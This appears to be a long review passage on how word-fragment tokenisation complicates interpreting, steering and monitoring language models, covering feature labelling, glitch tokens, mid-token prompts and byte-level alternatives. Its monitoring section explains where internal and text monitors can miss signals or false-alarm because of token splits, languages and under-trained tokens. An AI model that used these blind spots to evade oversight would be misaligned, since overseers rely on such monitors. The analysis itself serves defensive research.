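Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, found that features that respond to word fragments were among those their labelling method handled worst. Their autoencoder rounds each feature to 0 or 1, and its training discourages features from being active too often or together. They applied it to two small Llama 3.2 models.

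GPT-4.1 or its smaller version, GPT-4.1-mini, labelled the features. The model received five tokens that activated a feature, each with its sentence, and described what they had in common. The same model then received up to eight more examples, one at a time, and answered yes or no when asked whether the label described the token. The feature's score is the share of yes answers. In layer 14 of the smaller Llama model, 6,120 features were active often enough to test, and 35% of them scored zero with GPT-4.1.

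One of these is feature 5949, which was active in five sentences that the paper prints. Four contain "trembled", as in "her lip trembled", and the fifth begins "lem me guess". The labeller described the feature as "tokens related to trembling or shaking actions". That fits four of the five sentences, but the tokens, presumably "trem" and "lem", share the simpler property of ending in "em". The label then failed on every test example.

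At least two things could have produced the score of zero. The test examples may have contained words unrelated to trembling that also had a token ending in "em". Or they may have contained "trembled" again, and the model may have classified "trem" by itself as not describing an action.

The instructions probably contributed as well. They banned "non-semantic or non-linguistic terms" and gave "BPE Subword Token" as an example of a banned answer. They did allow "words ending in 'ing'", so a label about spelling wasn't strictly ruled out, but most of the worked examples concerned meaning or grammar. Feature 2410 fires in sentences with words such as "Bollywood", "fidgeted" and "convulsing". Its label, "abbreviations or truncated forms of words", was about as close as the labeller could come to "word fragments" without using a banned term, and it also scored zero.

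Cho, Yang and colleagues conclude that fragments "greatly confuse" the labelling model and that this is a drawback of interpreting features through tokens. Their examples show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Two of the four low-scoring features they print involve fragments, and the other two fire on function words such as "only" that appear in similar contexts.

### What a low label score shows

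A low score could mean that the feature responds to nothing consistent. It could also mean that the labeller missed a real pattern, or that the researchers displayed the wrong unit of text. To find out which, they would have to change one of these at a time:

| Change | Keep the same | What a higher score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Use a better labeller | Feature, display, instructions | The labeller missed a pattern |
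| Show complete words instead of tokens | Feature, labeller, instructions | The display hid the pattern |
| Allow labels about spelling | Feature, labeller, display | The instructions ruled out the right answer |

When Cho, Yang and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-4.1 as the labeller, the average score of their autoencoder's features rose by at most 0.04 in the five layers they tested, and in one layer it fell slightly. The stronger labeller therefore made little difference, but both models come from the same developer and were given the same tokens and instructions.

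Showing complete words would probably help with the "Schönhe" neuron, but it could worsen the label for feature 5949, because a labeller that saw "trembled" in full would be even more likely to write about trembling. For that feature, the labeller should see the token and be allowed to describe its letters. Tokens are therefore not the cause of every such failure.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained SAEs on passages rather than single tokens, using a model's average vector over 32 to 512 tokens. In a random sample of 1,000 features, 34.8% represented a consistent concept or function that no simple surface rule explained, compared with 17.2% for an SAE trained on single tokens. This suggests that token-bound features result partly from training on single tokens. But an SAE trained on passages learns different features, so the result can't show whether a badly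 labelled token-level feature had a meaning that its label missed.

The scoring rule also matters. The Binary Autoencoder test uses only tokens on which the feature fires, so a label as vague as "part of an English sentence" could score 1. Wang and colleagues also test labels on passages where the feature is inactive. If r₊ is the share of active passages the label fits and r₋ the share of inactive ones it correctly rejects, the score is

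2r₊r₋ / (r₊ + r₋).

A label that fits everything has r₊ = 1 and r₋ = 0, and so scores 0.

Features can also be tested without labels. Dooms and Wilhelm fed each token in the vocabulary to GPT-2 separately and recorded which features responded. The same procedure could show what feature 5949 does. If it fires on most tokens that end in "em" and few others, it is a spelling feature, regardless of its label's score. If it hardly responds to isolated tokens, the pattern must depend on context.

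Researchers can also delete a feature and see what changes. Cho, Wu and colleagues subtracted single-token features from the running vector and measured the model's score for the matching token. In 178 of the 208 layers they tested, across several models and SAEs, the score fell significantly more than when they subtracted comparable features. They excluded blank and special tokens from this experiment but not fragments, though the main results don't report fragments separately.

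The effects were often small. For features that stood for ordinary nouns, the largest group, only 13% of deletions changed the token's score by more than 0.1. The effects also varied with the choice of SAE. In Gemma-3-1B, the token kept roughly its original rank after 91% of deletions with one family of SAEs and 68% with another. So even if deleting feature 5949 changed nothing, Llama might still use the ending "em", since other features might carry the same information. Comparing tasks would be more informative, because a spelling feature should matter more when the model looks for a rhyme than when it describes someone who is afraid.

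## Controlling and monitoring a model that works in fragments

A model's answers are still readable even though fragments make its neurons and features harder to label. When Llama-2 writes "_n", "ort", "he" and "astern", the software joins the pieces, and the user sees "northeastern". The software also joins the pieces of any reasoning the model writes out before it answers, so someone checking that reasoning for signs of a bad plan reads ordinary words. The reasoning might still misrepresent how the model reached its answer, but that could happen just as easily if every token were a word.

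One small exception is that a model can output tokens that hold only part of a character, and the result may not decode to valid text (Land and Bartolo, 2024, *Fishing for Magikarp*).

Fragments cause more trouble for people who want to change a model's behavior or monitor its internals, because the tools for this mostly work on tokens and their vectors.

### Rules about which tokens a model may write

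One way to control a model's output is to add a number b to a token's score before the software turns the scores into probabilities. A negative b makes the token less likely. If its probability was p, it becomes

p·eᵇ / (1 − p + p·eᵇ).

Suppose a developer wants Google's Gemma 2 to use the word "admit" less often. According to *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2024), the model's tokeniser splits the word into "ad" and "mit", and "ad" is also a token in "adventure" and "advertisement". If "ad" has a probability of 10% and the developer subtracts 2 from its score, the probability falls to 1.5%. The probability of "admit" is the probability of "ad" multiplied by the probability of "mit" after "ad", and the subtraction changes only the first factor. So "adventure", "advertisement" and the word "ad" itself also become nearly seven times less likely. Raising the score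 to make "admit" more likely would make the other words more likely too.

The developer could instead lower the score of "mit" only when "ad" comes before it. That doesn't affect "adventure", but by then the model has written "ad" and has to finish some other word. The rule may also miss "Admit" at the start of a sentence, because a capital letter or a missing space can change the tokens. The vocabulary also allows other ways to write the same letters, so a rule about one sequence of tokens doesn't cover every way the model could write the word.

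Token probabilities can also be a poor guide to how likely a string is. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.2. After "natural language", the model gave "processing" a probability of 0.788 but "processin" only 0.0000135. Any text that continues with "processing" also continues with "processin", so "processin" must be at least as likely. Its figure is low because it counts only the case in which the model writes "processin" as separate tokens, and leaves out the single token "_processing". A program that used such figures to estimate the chance that a model writes a banned string could be wrong by a factor of tens of thousands.

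Applying the rule to the joined text avoids these problems, but the software then has to wait before showing a few tokens, because after "ad" it can't yet tell which word is coming.

### Steering a word that takes several tokens

Steering means adding a vector to a model's running vector to push the model towards or away from a concept. Editing changes the model's weights, so the effect is permanent. When a word spans several tokens, the researcher has to decide where to intervene and which vector to use.

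The obvious place to steer is at the last fragment, in a layer after the model has joined the fragments but before information about the word has reached other positions. This is an inference from experiments that studied how models join and copy words and weren't designed to find the best place to steer.

Editing a word by changing the embedding of a single fragment can affect other words that share the fragment. A change to "ad" meant for "admit" would also affect "adventure". A vector for the whole word avoids this, and swapping concepts with such vectors has changed some answers that did not change when first fragments were swapped.

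Valois and colleagues propose another way to represent whole words. Earlier researchers had represented a concept as a direction, for example by averaging the output vectors of "woman", "queen" and similar tokens. That works only for words with a token of their own. For most models, these make up less than 1% of the entries in Open Multilingual WordNet, a database that groups words from many languages by meaning. (The share in ordinary text is much higher, because the database contains many rare words and whole expressions.)

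Averaging the fragments of a longer word would lose their order, as with "black hole". Gemma 2's tokens "ad" and "mit" spell "admit", but in reverse they spell *mitad*, the Spanish for "half". Valois and colleagues therefore keep the vectors in a list. If u(w) is the model's output vector for token w, a word of t tokens becomes

W = [u(w₁), u(w₂), …, u(w_t)].

Mathematicians call such a list a frame if none of its vectors is a weighted sum of the others. The similarity of two words A and B, with k₁ and k₂ tokens, is

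ρ(A, B) = Σ aⱼᵀ M bⱼ / √(k₁k₂),

where the sum stops at the end of the shorter word. The vectors have length 1 after rescaling by M, which is chosen so that unrelated concepts come out roughly perpendicular. The formula compares first token with first token, second with second, and so on. For "admit" and *mitad*, it compares "ad" with "mit" twice, so the two words count as similar only if those two tokens are.

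The researchers represent a concept by taking all the words in one WordNet group and computing the frame closest to them on average. They pad shorter words with zeros. They can also subtract one concept from another, such as "man" from "woman".

The formula assumes that matching positions hold matching content, but tokenisers don't split synonyms in matching places. If one word has a single token and its synonym has four, the formula compares that token with only the first of the four. Even if those two tokens match perfectly, the similarity is only 1/√(1 × 4) = 0.5.

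The evidence that models represent words as frames is thin. More than 99% of the WordNet words qualify as frames, but each word's vectors have thousands of dimensions, and a few different vectors in so large a space will nearly always qualify. Valois and colleagues acknowledge that the number of dimensions makes this more likely. They also found that words resemble the frame of their own concept, while random frames don't. But they had computed each concept's frame from those same words, so some resemblance was guaranteed.

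They then used the frames to guide a model's writing. At each step, the method takes the k most likely next tokens, checks how well the model's last few vectors would match the chosen concept after adding each one, and keeps the token with the best match. If the text so far is "I like", the candidates are "beef", "football" and "fruits", and the concept is "vegetarian", the method picks "fruits". This is closer to an output rule than to steering because it leaves the model's internal vectors unchanged, though the rule is about a concept instead of a string.

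The main test used Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, at least 1,000 sentences per language, and the concept "woman minus man". Without guidance, the text drifted towards "man". Guidance partly offset the drift, and a larger k had a stronger effect, although large values can make the text incoherent. Hindi and Thai text responded much more than text in the other six languages. Valois and colleagues tested only this concept, for lack of resources. They measured success with the same score that the method maximises, so we can't tell whether a reader would notice the difference. The main experiments also don't compare frames with a single vector per word, so it isn't clear whether the method works because it keeps the fragments in order. The published version, *The Frame Representation Hypothesis*, adds a fourth model family, Qwen-2-VL.

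### Prompts that stop inside a token

Fragments can also lead a model to continue a text incorrectly. Suppose a prompt ends with "natural language processin", which any reader would complete with a "g". Llama-3.2-1B receives the last word as "_process" and "in", and it gives "g" a probability of only 0.002.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's training. The tokeniser always writes "processing" as a single token, so the model never saw "g" follow "_process" and "in". The model has learned to predict the tokeniser's behaviour as well as the language, so the two fragments are evidence that the word is not "processing".

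English speakers rarely run into this, because tokens don't normally extend across the space after a word, so a prompt that ends with a complete word also ends with a complete token. Chat programs mostly avoid it too, since they put special tokens between the user's message and the reply. But Chinese has no spaces, German joins words into compounds, and code often has several punctuation marks in one token. Across seven tokenisers, Xu and colleagues found that 14% to 25% of word boundaries in Chinese fell inside a token, as did 3% to 38% in German. In code, where they looked at the boundaries after punctuation marks, the share was above 50% for every tokeniser except Gemma's.

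They then asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied the start of the repetition, ending it at a word boundary inside a token. For comparison, they cut the same prompts back to the nearest token boundary. They also tested two repairs. The table shows how often Qwen3-32B continued correctly:

| Text | Prompt ends inside a token | Prompt cut back | Token healing | ByteSampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
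| Chinese | 15.4% | 93.9% | 99.1% | 100% |
| German | 16.4% | 89.5% | 83.2% | 100% |
| Code | 5.1% | 88.5% | 94.1% | 100% |

The other models tested lost between 61 and 96 percentage points. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and often did worse, possibly because they had learned the tokeniser's patterns more thoroughly.

Zheng and colleagues found that models cope well with text split in unusual ways, but their models only had to understand these splits. Here the model has to continue one, which means producing a sequence of tokens it never saw in training.

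Token healing removes the last token of the prompt and has the model generate a new one that begins with the removed text. It fails when the bad split starts before the last token. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) gives the example of "Hello, worl", which token healing turns into "Hello, worlwide" instead of "Hello, world". ByteSampler considers every valid sequence of tokens that covers the prompt, including those whose last token runs past its end. On average, this took about one extra model run or less. The same approach could give correct probabilities for strings such as "processin", so it would also help with output rules.

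Developers can also prepare a model during training. To do this, DeepSeek-V3's developers randomly split some tokens made of several punctuation marks, but they haven't published a test of how much it helped.

### Tokens that a model hardly saw in training

Developers usually build the tokeniser first, often from a smaller collection of text than the model's training data. If a string is frequent in the tokeniser's text but almost absent from the training data, it can get a place in the vocabulary even though the model has little chance to learn what to do with it. Land and Bartolo call these under-trained tokens, and they are also known as glitch tokens because of the odd behaviour they can cause.

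The best-known example is "_SolidGoldMagikarp", from GPT-2's vocabulary. Land and Bartolo didn't find it among the worst cases in GPT-2, but they did in GPT-J and Phi-2, which use the same tokeniser and were trained on other data. Some of these tokens are left over from byte-pair encoding, such as "_TheNitrome", which was a step towards the username "_TheNitromeFan". Others come from a single document. StarCoder2, a model for writing code, has several long tokens from one that repeated placeholder text to show how long a Java variable name can be. According to *From Where Words Come* (2026), variable names and their parts make up 44% of the under-trained tokens studied in StarCoder2.

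Such tokens leave a trace in the model's weights. In a model with separate tables for input and output vectors, training changes a token's input embedding only when the token occurs in the text. Otherwise the embedding keeps its small starting values or shrinks towards zero, because training routinely shrinks unused weights. Land and Bartolo therefore looked for short embeddings in these models. For models that use one table for both, they averaged the vectors of tokens known to be unused and used the cosine to find other tokens whose vectors point in nearly the same direction. They then prompted the model to repeat each of the 2% of tokens that looked most suspicious, and counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1%.

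The method worked well on OLMo, an open model whose public training data allowed a check. The measures closely tracked how often each token occurred in that data. When Land and Bartolo prompted OLMo with its entire vocabulary, 191 tokens failed, and 175 of those were among the suspicious 2%. Across the models they examined, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary was severely under-trained.

A model that receives one of these tokens may misread it, invent something or repeat itself endlessly. Newer models have the problem too. Willison (2025) describes how DeepSeek-V3 and R1 took the token "_Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-5, when asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The two meanings are close, so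 GPT-5 may have learned roughly what the token means without learning to reproduce it.

The largest recent survey is by Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*. They asked ten models to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Failed at least one test | Failed to repeat the token |
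|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 17.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 13.8% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 11.9% | 6.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 19.5% | 9.6% |

These figures are better read as counts of the tokens that models handle unreliably than as evidence that a tenth of each vocabulary was missing from the training data. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 556 tokens, or 0.4%, in Llama-3-8B, whose vocabulary is the same size as Llama-3.1-8B's. Tang and colleagues counted any inexact copy as a failure and included tokens that are only part of a character. The larger Llama model also failed on fewer tokens than the smaller one with the same vocabulary, so some failures probably reflect the model's general ability.

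Developers can also look for such tokens without running the model. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) computed a score using only the output weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and the score identified a Chinese token already well known as a glitch token.

Tang and colleagues deleted the merges that create bad tokens, so that the model would receive smaller pieces it handles better. Afterwards, 37% of the bad tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 41% in Qwen3.8-27B passed the tests, but the total number of failures rose because good tokens are often built from bad ones. For example, Qwen's tokeniser forms "Infrastructure" from the bad token "rastructure". Without that merge, it split "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model failed on a word it had handled before.

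GlitchPatch replaces a bad token only where it appears in the final sequence, without changing the tokeniser. For each bad token, it tests several ways of splitting the string and keeps the one the model handles best. This fixed 85% of the bad tokens on average. Always splitting into single characters fixed about half at most, so finer pieces aren't necessarily better. The results were less impressive on practical tasks, such as answering questions about a name or completing an identifier in code, where average accuracy on text with bad tokens rose from 45% to 68%.

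A single token isn't always better for the model than fragments. When a long token is under-trained, meaning the model has hardly seen it, the model can do better with shorter pieces that it has often seen elsewhere.

### Where an internal monitor should read

An internal monitor checks a model's vectors as the model runs and raises an alarm if they match something worrying. Experiments have shown that mid-word prompts and under-trained tokens cause failures, but the risk that fragments pose for monitors is mostly inferred. None of the studies described here shows a monitor missing a harmful plan because of how a word was split.

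A monitor searching for a particular word or name works best when it reads the last fragment, in a layer where the model has already joined the pieces. At an earlier fragment, it may find a different word, such as "Lay" in "Layla". A monitor that relies on a lens also has the problem that some concepts have no token for the lens to list.

While the model is writing, the monitor usually cannot detect that a word has ended until the model produces the next token. The software could hold each word back until then, which would add a short delay.

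The monitor could also read every position and raise an alarm if any of them looks suspicious, but finely split text then produces more false alarms. If each position has an independent chance f of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in n positions is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

CLEAR's example sentence takes 13 tokens in English and 78 in Amharic with GPT-5's tokeniser. With f at 0.1%, the chance of a false alarm is 1.3% in English and 7.5% in Amharic. Averaging over all positions can instead miss a signal. If only one position carries the signal, the average reduces it to a thirteenth of its strength in English and a seventy-eighth in Amharic. The real differences could be smaller, because neighbouring positions aren't independent and a model may hold a plan at many positions at once. Still, a threshold set on English text may not suit other languages.

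Valois and colleagues use a probe that compares the vectors in a concept's frame, in order, with the same number of the latest positions in the text. If the frame has four vectors and the text ends in a two-token word, the probe compares the word's fragments with the third and fourth vectors, although the frame was built with two-token words in the first and second places. They don't test how much this mismatch matters, or compare their method with reading only the last fragment.

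A monitor should also account for words whose fragments the model has failed to join. Busigin and Pinter's early-layer probe for detecting these words could show when a reading is unreliable. Under-trained tokens may need a separate check, because *GlitchProber* (2024) found that they can trigger abnormal values inside a model, and a monitor trained on ordinary text may never have been exposed to such values.

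Developers who monitor the text instead of the vectors don't have to choose which position to monitor. But a text filter and the model it protects may split the same text differently, so developers should test the two together.

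## Whether other units of text would be easier to interpret

If word fragments make language models hard to interpret, replacing them should help. Developers can build tokens from meaningful word parts, enlarge the vocabulary, add whole words to an already trained model, or have the model read bytes and group them itself.

To measure whether different units make a model more transparent, researchers would need to compare how well people or automatic labellers can explain two models that differ only in their units. For example, they could ask people to predict from attribution scores how deleting a word changes each model's answer. Research on new units mostly measures accuracy, speed and token counts instead.

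### Tokens that follow word parts

Turkish is a good language for testing word-part tokens because many of its words are a stem followed by a chain of suffixes. *Kitaplarımızda*, "in our books", is kitap (book) + lar (plural) + ımız (our) + da (in). Each part adds much the same meaning wherever it occurs, so an explanation of one token could apply to many words.

To split words this way, the tokeniser needs a program that applies the grammar of the language. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (Altinok, 2026) used a Turkish word analyser called Zeyrek together with spaCy, a general language-processing library. Many languages have no such analyser. Names like "Calgary" have no meaningful parts in modern use, so the tokeniser must still keep them whole or cut them arbitrarily.

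Ordinary tokenisers find only some of the right boundaries. Suppose one splits *kitaplarımızda* into ki + tap + lar + ımız + da. Counting the end of the word, it places five boundaries, and these include all four correct ones. Its precision P is 4/5, its recall R is 4/4, and the usual combined score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 8/9 ≈ 0.89.

Altinok trained tokenisers with WordPiece, a method similar to BPE. On a general set of suffixed words, the tokenisers with practical vocabulary sizes averaged an F1 of about 0.60 and reproduced the complete split only about 1% of the time.

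A model with word-part tokens scored about 75 out of 100 at finding names in text, compared with 70 for single letters and 50 for whole words. BERTurk, an established Turkish model with an ordinary tokeniser, scored 77. BERTurk is a transformer trained on a large amount of text, while the word-part model is a small network of an older type, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the tokens.

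Altinok also coloured example sentences by attribution score. With word-part tokens, negative suffixes stood out when the model classified sentences, and endings for number, case and tense stood out when it identified parts of speech. A reader who knows Turkish can understand why a negative suffix would matter, but it is harder to see why a piece like "ort" would.

These heatmaps show what word-part explanations could look like, but not whether they are better. Altinok shows one or two sentences per task and describes the inspection as qualitative. Nobody tried to use the heatmaps to predict what a model would do. Altinok also writes that mid-sized tokenisers give more faithful explanations, judging by how steeply the model's confidence falls as the highest-scoring tokens are removed, but reports no figures for this.

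One of the examples supports the opposite conclusion. The smallest WordPiece vocabulary splits the ungrammatical word "kullanmabilen" into kullan + ma + bil + en, matching its stem and suffixes, while a larger one splits it into kullanma + bilen. Altinok finds the larger vocabulary's heatmap clearer because the score is concentrated on fewer pieces, although each piece combines two word parts.

Another set of heatmaps can't show the role of word parts. To make different tokenisers comparable, Altinok added up the scores of a word's fragments and divided the total evenly among them, so every suffix has the same colour as its stem. It is reasonable to expect word-part tokens to be more transparent, but nobody in this research has measured this yet.

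### Larger vocabularies and tokens of several words

A larger vocabulary has room for more whole words. In Altinok's largest collection of text, Turkish words averaged 6.6 tokens with a vocabulary of 2,000 and 1.18 with one of 128,000. Training a model took 74 hours with the small vocabulary and 34 with the large one, because the text contained fewer tokens.

A larger vocabulary makes the model's tables larger, though. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, as in Llama-2-7B, an embedding table contains 131 million numbers for 32,000 tokens and 819 million for 200,000. The model also has little chance to learn what rare tokens mean.

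The words that are still split aren't always split well. Altinok's large vocabularies cut *evleriniz*, "your houses", into evlerini + z. They also make single tokens out of whole inflected words such as *görülebilirdi*, "it could be seen". A person can read that token easily, but an attribution score for it can't show whether the stem or the tense mattered.

Ordinary BPE never produces a token for a phrase, because the tokeniser first splits the text at spaces and merges can't cross those splits (*SuperBPE*, 2025). SuperBPE learns ordinary tokens up to a chosen vocabulary size, then lets later merges join words. *Faster Superword Tokenization* (Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter, 2026) calls the resulting tokens superwords and compares SuperBPE with BoundlessBPE, a similar method that can choose automatically when to start joining words. The paper's software trains either tokeniser on a gigabyte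 of text in about ten minutes, more than 600 times faster than before.

A superword tokeniser could give "black hole" its own token, and a lens could then list it. But the tokeniser still selects strings by frequency, so it is much more likely to add "of the" than "black hole", and no vocabulary can include every name and phrase. Llama-3 has about four times as many tokens as Llama-2, and a larger share of the units it appears to assemble internally are phrases. Larger vocabularies should make more token labels readable, but these studies don't test whether they make the model's behaviour easier to explain.

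Even their effect on performance is hard to measure. Researchers usually compare tokenisers by bits per byte, the number of bits a model needs to encode a text divided by the text's length in bytes:

bits per byte = tokens per byte × bits per token.

*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that bits per byte is not a neutral measure, though many papers treat it as one. An untrained model that gives all V of its tokens the same probability needs log₂ V bits per token. If it has 32,768 tokens with an average length of four bytes, it scores 15/4 = 3.75 bits per byte. An untrained model that reads single bytes has 256 possible tokens and scores 8, so the first model appears more than twice as good even though neither has learned anything.

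SuperBPE benefits from the same effect. With vocabularies of 200,000, an untrained model scores 0.88 bits per byte lower with the published SuperBPE tokeniser than with the BPE one, because superwords cover the text in fewer tokens. Among trained models with 85 different tokenisers, Schaeffer and Koyejo found only weak correlations between bits per byte and test scores, from +0.02 for grammar to −0.30 for mathematics. A lower figure means the model compresses the text better, but it doesn't establish that the model is more capable, and it has no direct bearing on whether a person can interpret the model.

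### Adding whole words to a trained model

Developers can also extend an existing model's vocabulary, commonly by continuing the BPE merges on new text. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a vocabulary that grew from 64,400 to 125,017 entries while keeping 63,151 of the old tokens. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes adding 32,000 entries for eight Indian languages to a vocabulary of 131,072. Because BPE chooses the new entries by frequency, many of them can be fragments too.

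Kaplan and colleagues instead added words that the model already seems to represent as units. For each multi-token word, they found the earliest layer at which Llama-2-7B could repeat the word from its last fragment's vector. They learned two rotations, one from that layer's vectors to the input embeddings and one to the output vectors, using tokens the model already had. Applying these to the new word's vector gave it a first version ê of its embedding. They then trained a correction matrix W, shared by all the new words, so that the final embedding was

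e = ê + Wê.

They corrected the output vectors in the same way. The training took up to 30 minutes on one processor and left the rest of the model unchanged. The researchers didn't add any word that the model could never repeat from the word's last fragment.

They compared their method with a simpler one that averages the embeddings of a word's fragments. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was correct:

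| Text | Original model | Entries from the model's own vectors | Entries from averaged fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 52.2% | 51.9% | 47.3% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 51.7% | 51.1% | 47.9% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 53.5% | 53.2% | 21.1% |

The new vocabulary entries reduced the number of tokens by 10.5% to 14.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the model could still write the added words in fragments. When the next word in the English text was one of them, the model's top prediction was the new token in 17.1% of cases and the word's old first fragment in another 11.3%. A rule or monitor for such a word would have to cover both the new token and the old fragments.

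Mehta and colleagues tested this approach in 14 languages, mainly with the model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its tokeniser uses about ten times as many tokens for text in Odia, an Indian language, as for English text with a similar number of characters. For languages the tokeniser splits badly, choosing new entries from words the model could already decode gave a better balance of accuracy and token savings than continuing BPE. Using the model's own vectors for the new entries improved scores by about 20 points over simpler methods in several languages with non-Latin scripts, but averaging the fragments' vectors worked best in Latin-script languages.

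Few complete words qualify when there is little text, so the researchers also developed FragMend, which adds pieces of words that the model can decode. With 1,000 training texts, it found two to three times as many entries and made tokenisation up to three times as efficient for languages such as Burmese. It was at least as accurate as whole words in Gujarati, Hindi and Serbian. Accuracy fell in languages that Qwen3 doesn't officially support, including Amharic and Scottish Gaelic, probably because the model's vectors for those words were poor.

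FragMend also has to handle fragments whose role depends on the word they appear in. The model produces different vectors for "the" in "they" and in "either", but a vocabulary entry can have only one embedding. The researchers tried either averaging the candidate vectors or using the one from the word in which the model formed the fragment earliest. The second option worked better in Gujarati and Odia. A method that saves tokens by adding longer fragments may do little to help a person read them.

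Neither team measured transparency, but Kaplan and colleagues' method would allow an unusually fair test. Researchers could add "northeastern" to Llama-2's vocabulary, keep the core weights fixed, and check whether a lens now lists the word where it previously listed only fragments. If it did, the model must already have held the information, and the lens didn't show it because the word was missing from the vocabulary.

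### Models that read bytes

A model that reads bytes needs no tokeniser, because its vocabulary is the standard 256 byte values. It receives the letters of every English word directly, so researchers don't have to work out how much information about spelling its embeddings contain. The main drawback is that its input sequences are about four times as long, since a typical token covers about four bytes.

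*Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared byte models with models that use an ordinary vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The byte models predicted text better (fewer bits per byte) when both kinds had the same number of parameters, but the ordinary models always did better when both were trained with the same amount of computation. The byte models were also helped by a different training schedule and extra embeddings for short sequences of bytes, which the ordinary models lacked. On a test of manipulating letters and words, the byte model with a billion parameters scored 99.6% and the ordinary one scored 76.4%.

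The researchers also recorded where the byte model's attention went as it copied strings of English words with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, the model attended to a few positions near the ends of words, and kept attending to the same position while writing several letters in a row. This resembles what happens in Llama-2, where the last fragment of a word comes to represent the whole word.

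Attention alone doesn't show that these positions hold all the information the model needs. Wang and colleagues therefore used a smaller byte model to divide texts into short spans, and replaced the separate vectors in each span with their average. The larger model could run seven of its 28 layers (21 to 27) on these averages and still perform close to normal on various tasks.

So those layers don't need a separate vector for every byte. But another model chose the spans, so the experiment doesn't show that this model uses the same ones. It also doesn't show what any span means. Averaging did much more damage in the ordinary model. If the spans there also contained about four tokens, each average would have mixed several words, which could explain much of the difference.

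A byte is an even worse unit of explanation than a fragment. The letter "e" occurs in so many words that its score in one sentence is almost useless for predicting its role in another, and a single byte of an Amharic letter can't be displayed as text. The logit lens would also work badly because it could list only 256 values, so for a state that represented a black hole, the best it could show would be the byte for "b".

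The main objection to changing the units is that any model has to combine small pieces of text into larger ones. A model given fragments has to combine parts of words, one with a larger vocabulary has to combine words into names and phrases, and one given bytes has to do all the combining itself. Yang and colleagues found that even ordinary models, when given single characters, rebuild many of their usual tokens. New units can change how much of this work the tokeniser does, but they can't remove the need for it.

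### Boundaries that a model learns

One reply to the objection is that researchers can at least make the grouping visible. Some byte models use a separate component to divide the text, and researchers can inspect its decisions. In the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), for example, the first layers combine bytes into chunks of varying length, the middle layers process the chunks, and the last layers turn them back into bytes. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), BLT places chunk boundaries based on how uncertain the next byte is and matches ordinary models at scale.

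H-Net, a more recent design, learns its boundaries along with the rest of the model. *H-Net++* (2025), which adapts the idea to languages with complex word forms, computes the probability of a boundary at byte t as

π_t = σ(w · h_t + b),

where h_t is the vector at that byte, w and b are learned, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. A researcher can print these probabilities for any text. In an ordinary model, by contrast, the grouping is spread over attention and feed-forward layers, and researchers have to infer it from probes and patching.

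Some learned boundaries make sense to a reader. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) reports that a version of its model, H-Net, with one level of chunks mostly cuts at spaces, and that a version with two levels often groups phrases like "the backbone" and "such as". For Persian, *H-Net++* reports that its learned boundaries matched the correct boundaries of word parts with an F1 of about 0.74.

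Some learned chunks look much like the word fragments they were meant to replace. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) gives an example in which the usual H-Net method cuts "checking" after "ch", puts "ecking" in the same chunk as "the", and divides "model" among three chunks. The paper's method keeps both words whole, but a single passage doesn't show how often it succeeds.

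A byte-level model can learn to copy a tokeniser. *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries* (2026) finds that this happened with Bolmo, a byte-level model that its developers converted from OLMo, an ordinary model. Bolmo's boundaries barely differ from those of OLMo's tokeniser, with disagreement measured as 1 − F1, using the same F1 score as for Turkish word parts. Such a model would do very little to avoid arbitrary splits. Comparing learned boundaries with those of word parts, as *H-Net++* does, is a better guide to how readable the chunks are.

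Displaying the boundaries is useful only if readers know what they represent. *SOMBRERO* (2026), which studies how to measure and steer boundary placement, marks the start of each chunk in red. When a mark falls on a space, the model still predicted the space from the previous chunk, and the extra computation goes into predicting the first letter of the next word. The paper's main measure of placement, boundary enrichment, is how strongly chunk starts concentrate on bytes that are hard to predict, which are often, but not necessarily, at the starts of words.

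The reply to the objection is therefore only partly right. Learned boundaries show where a model groups text, which ordinary models don't, but they don't show what the model does with a chunk. Because the boundaries depend on context, the same word could also be cut differently in two sentences. To label the vector for "the backbone", researchers would still need probes, patching or a method like Concept Lens. The studies described here don't report whether those tools work better on learned chunks than on ordinary tokens.
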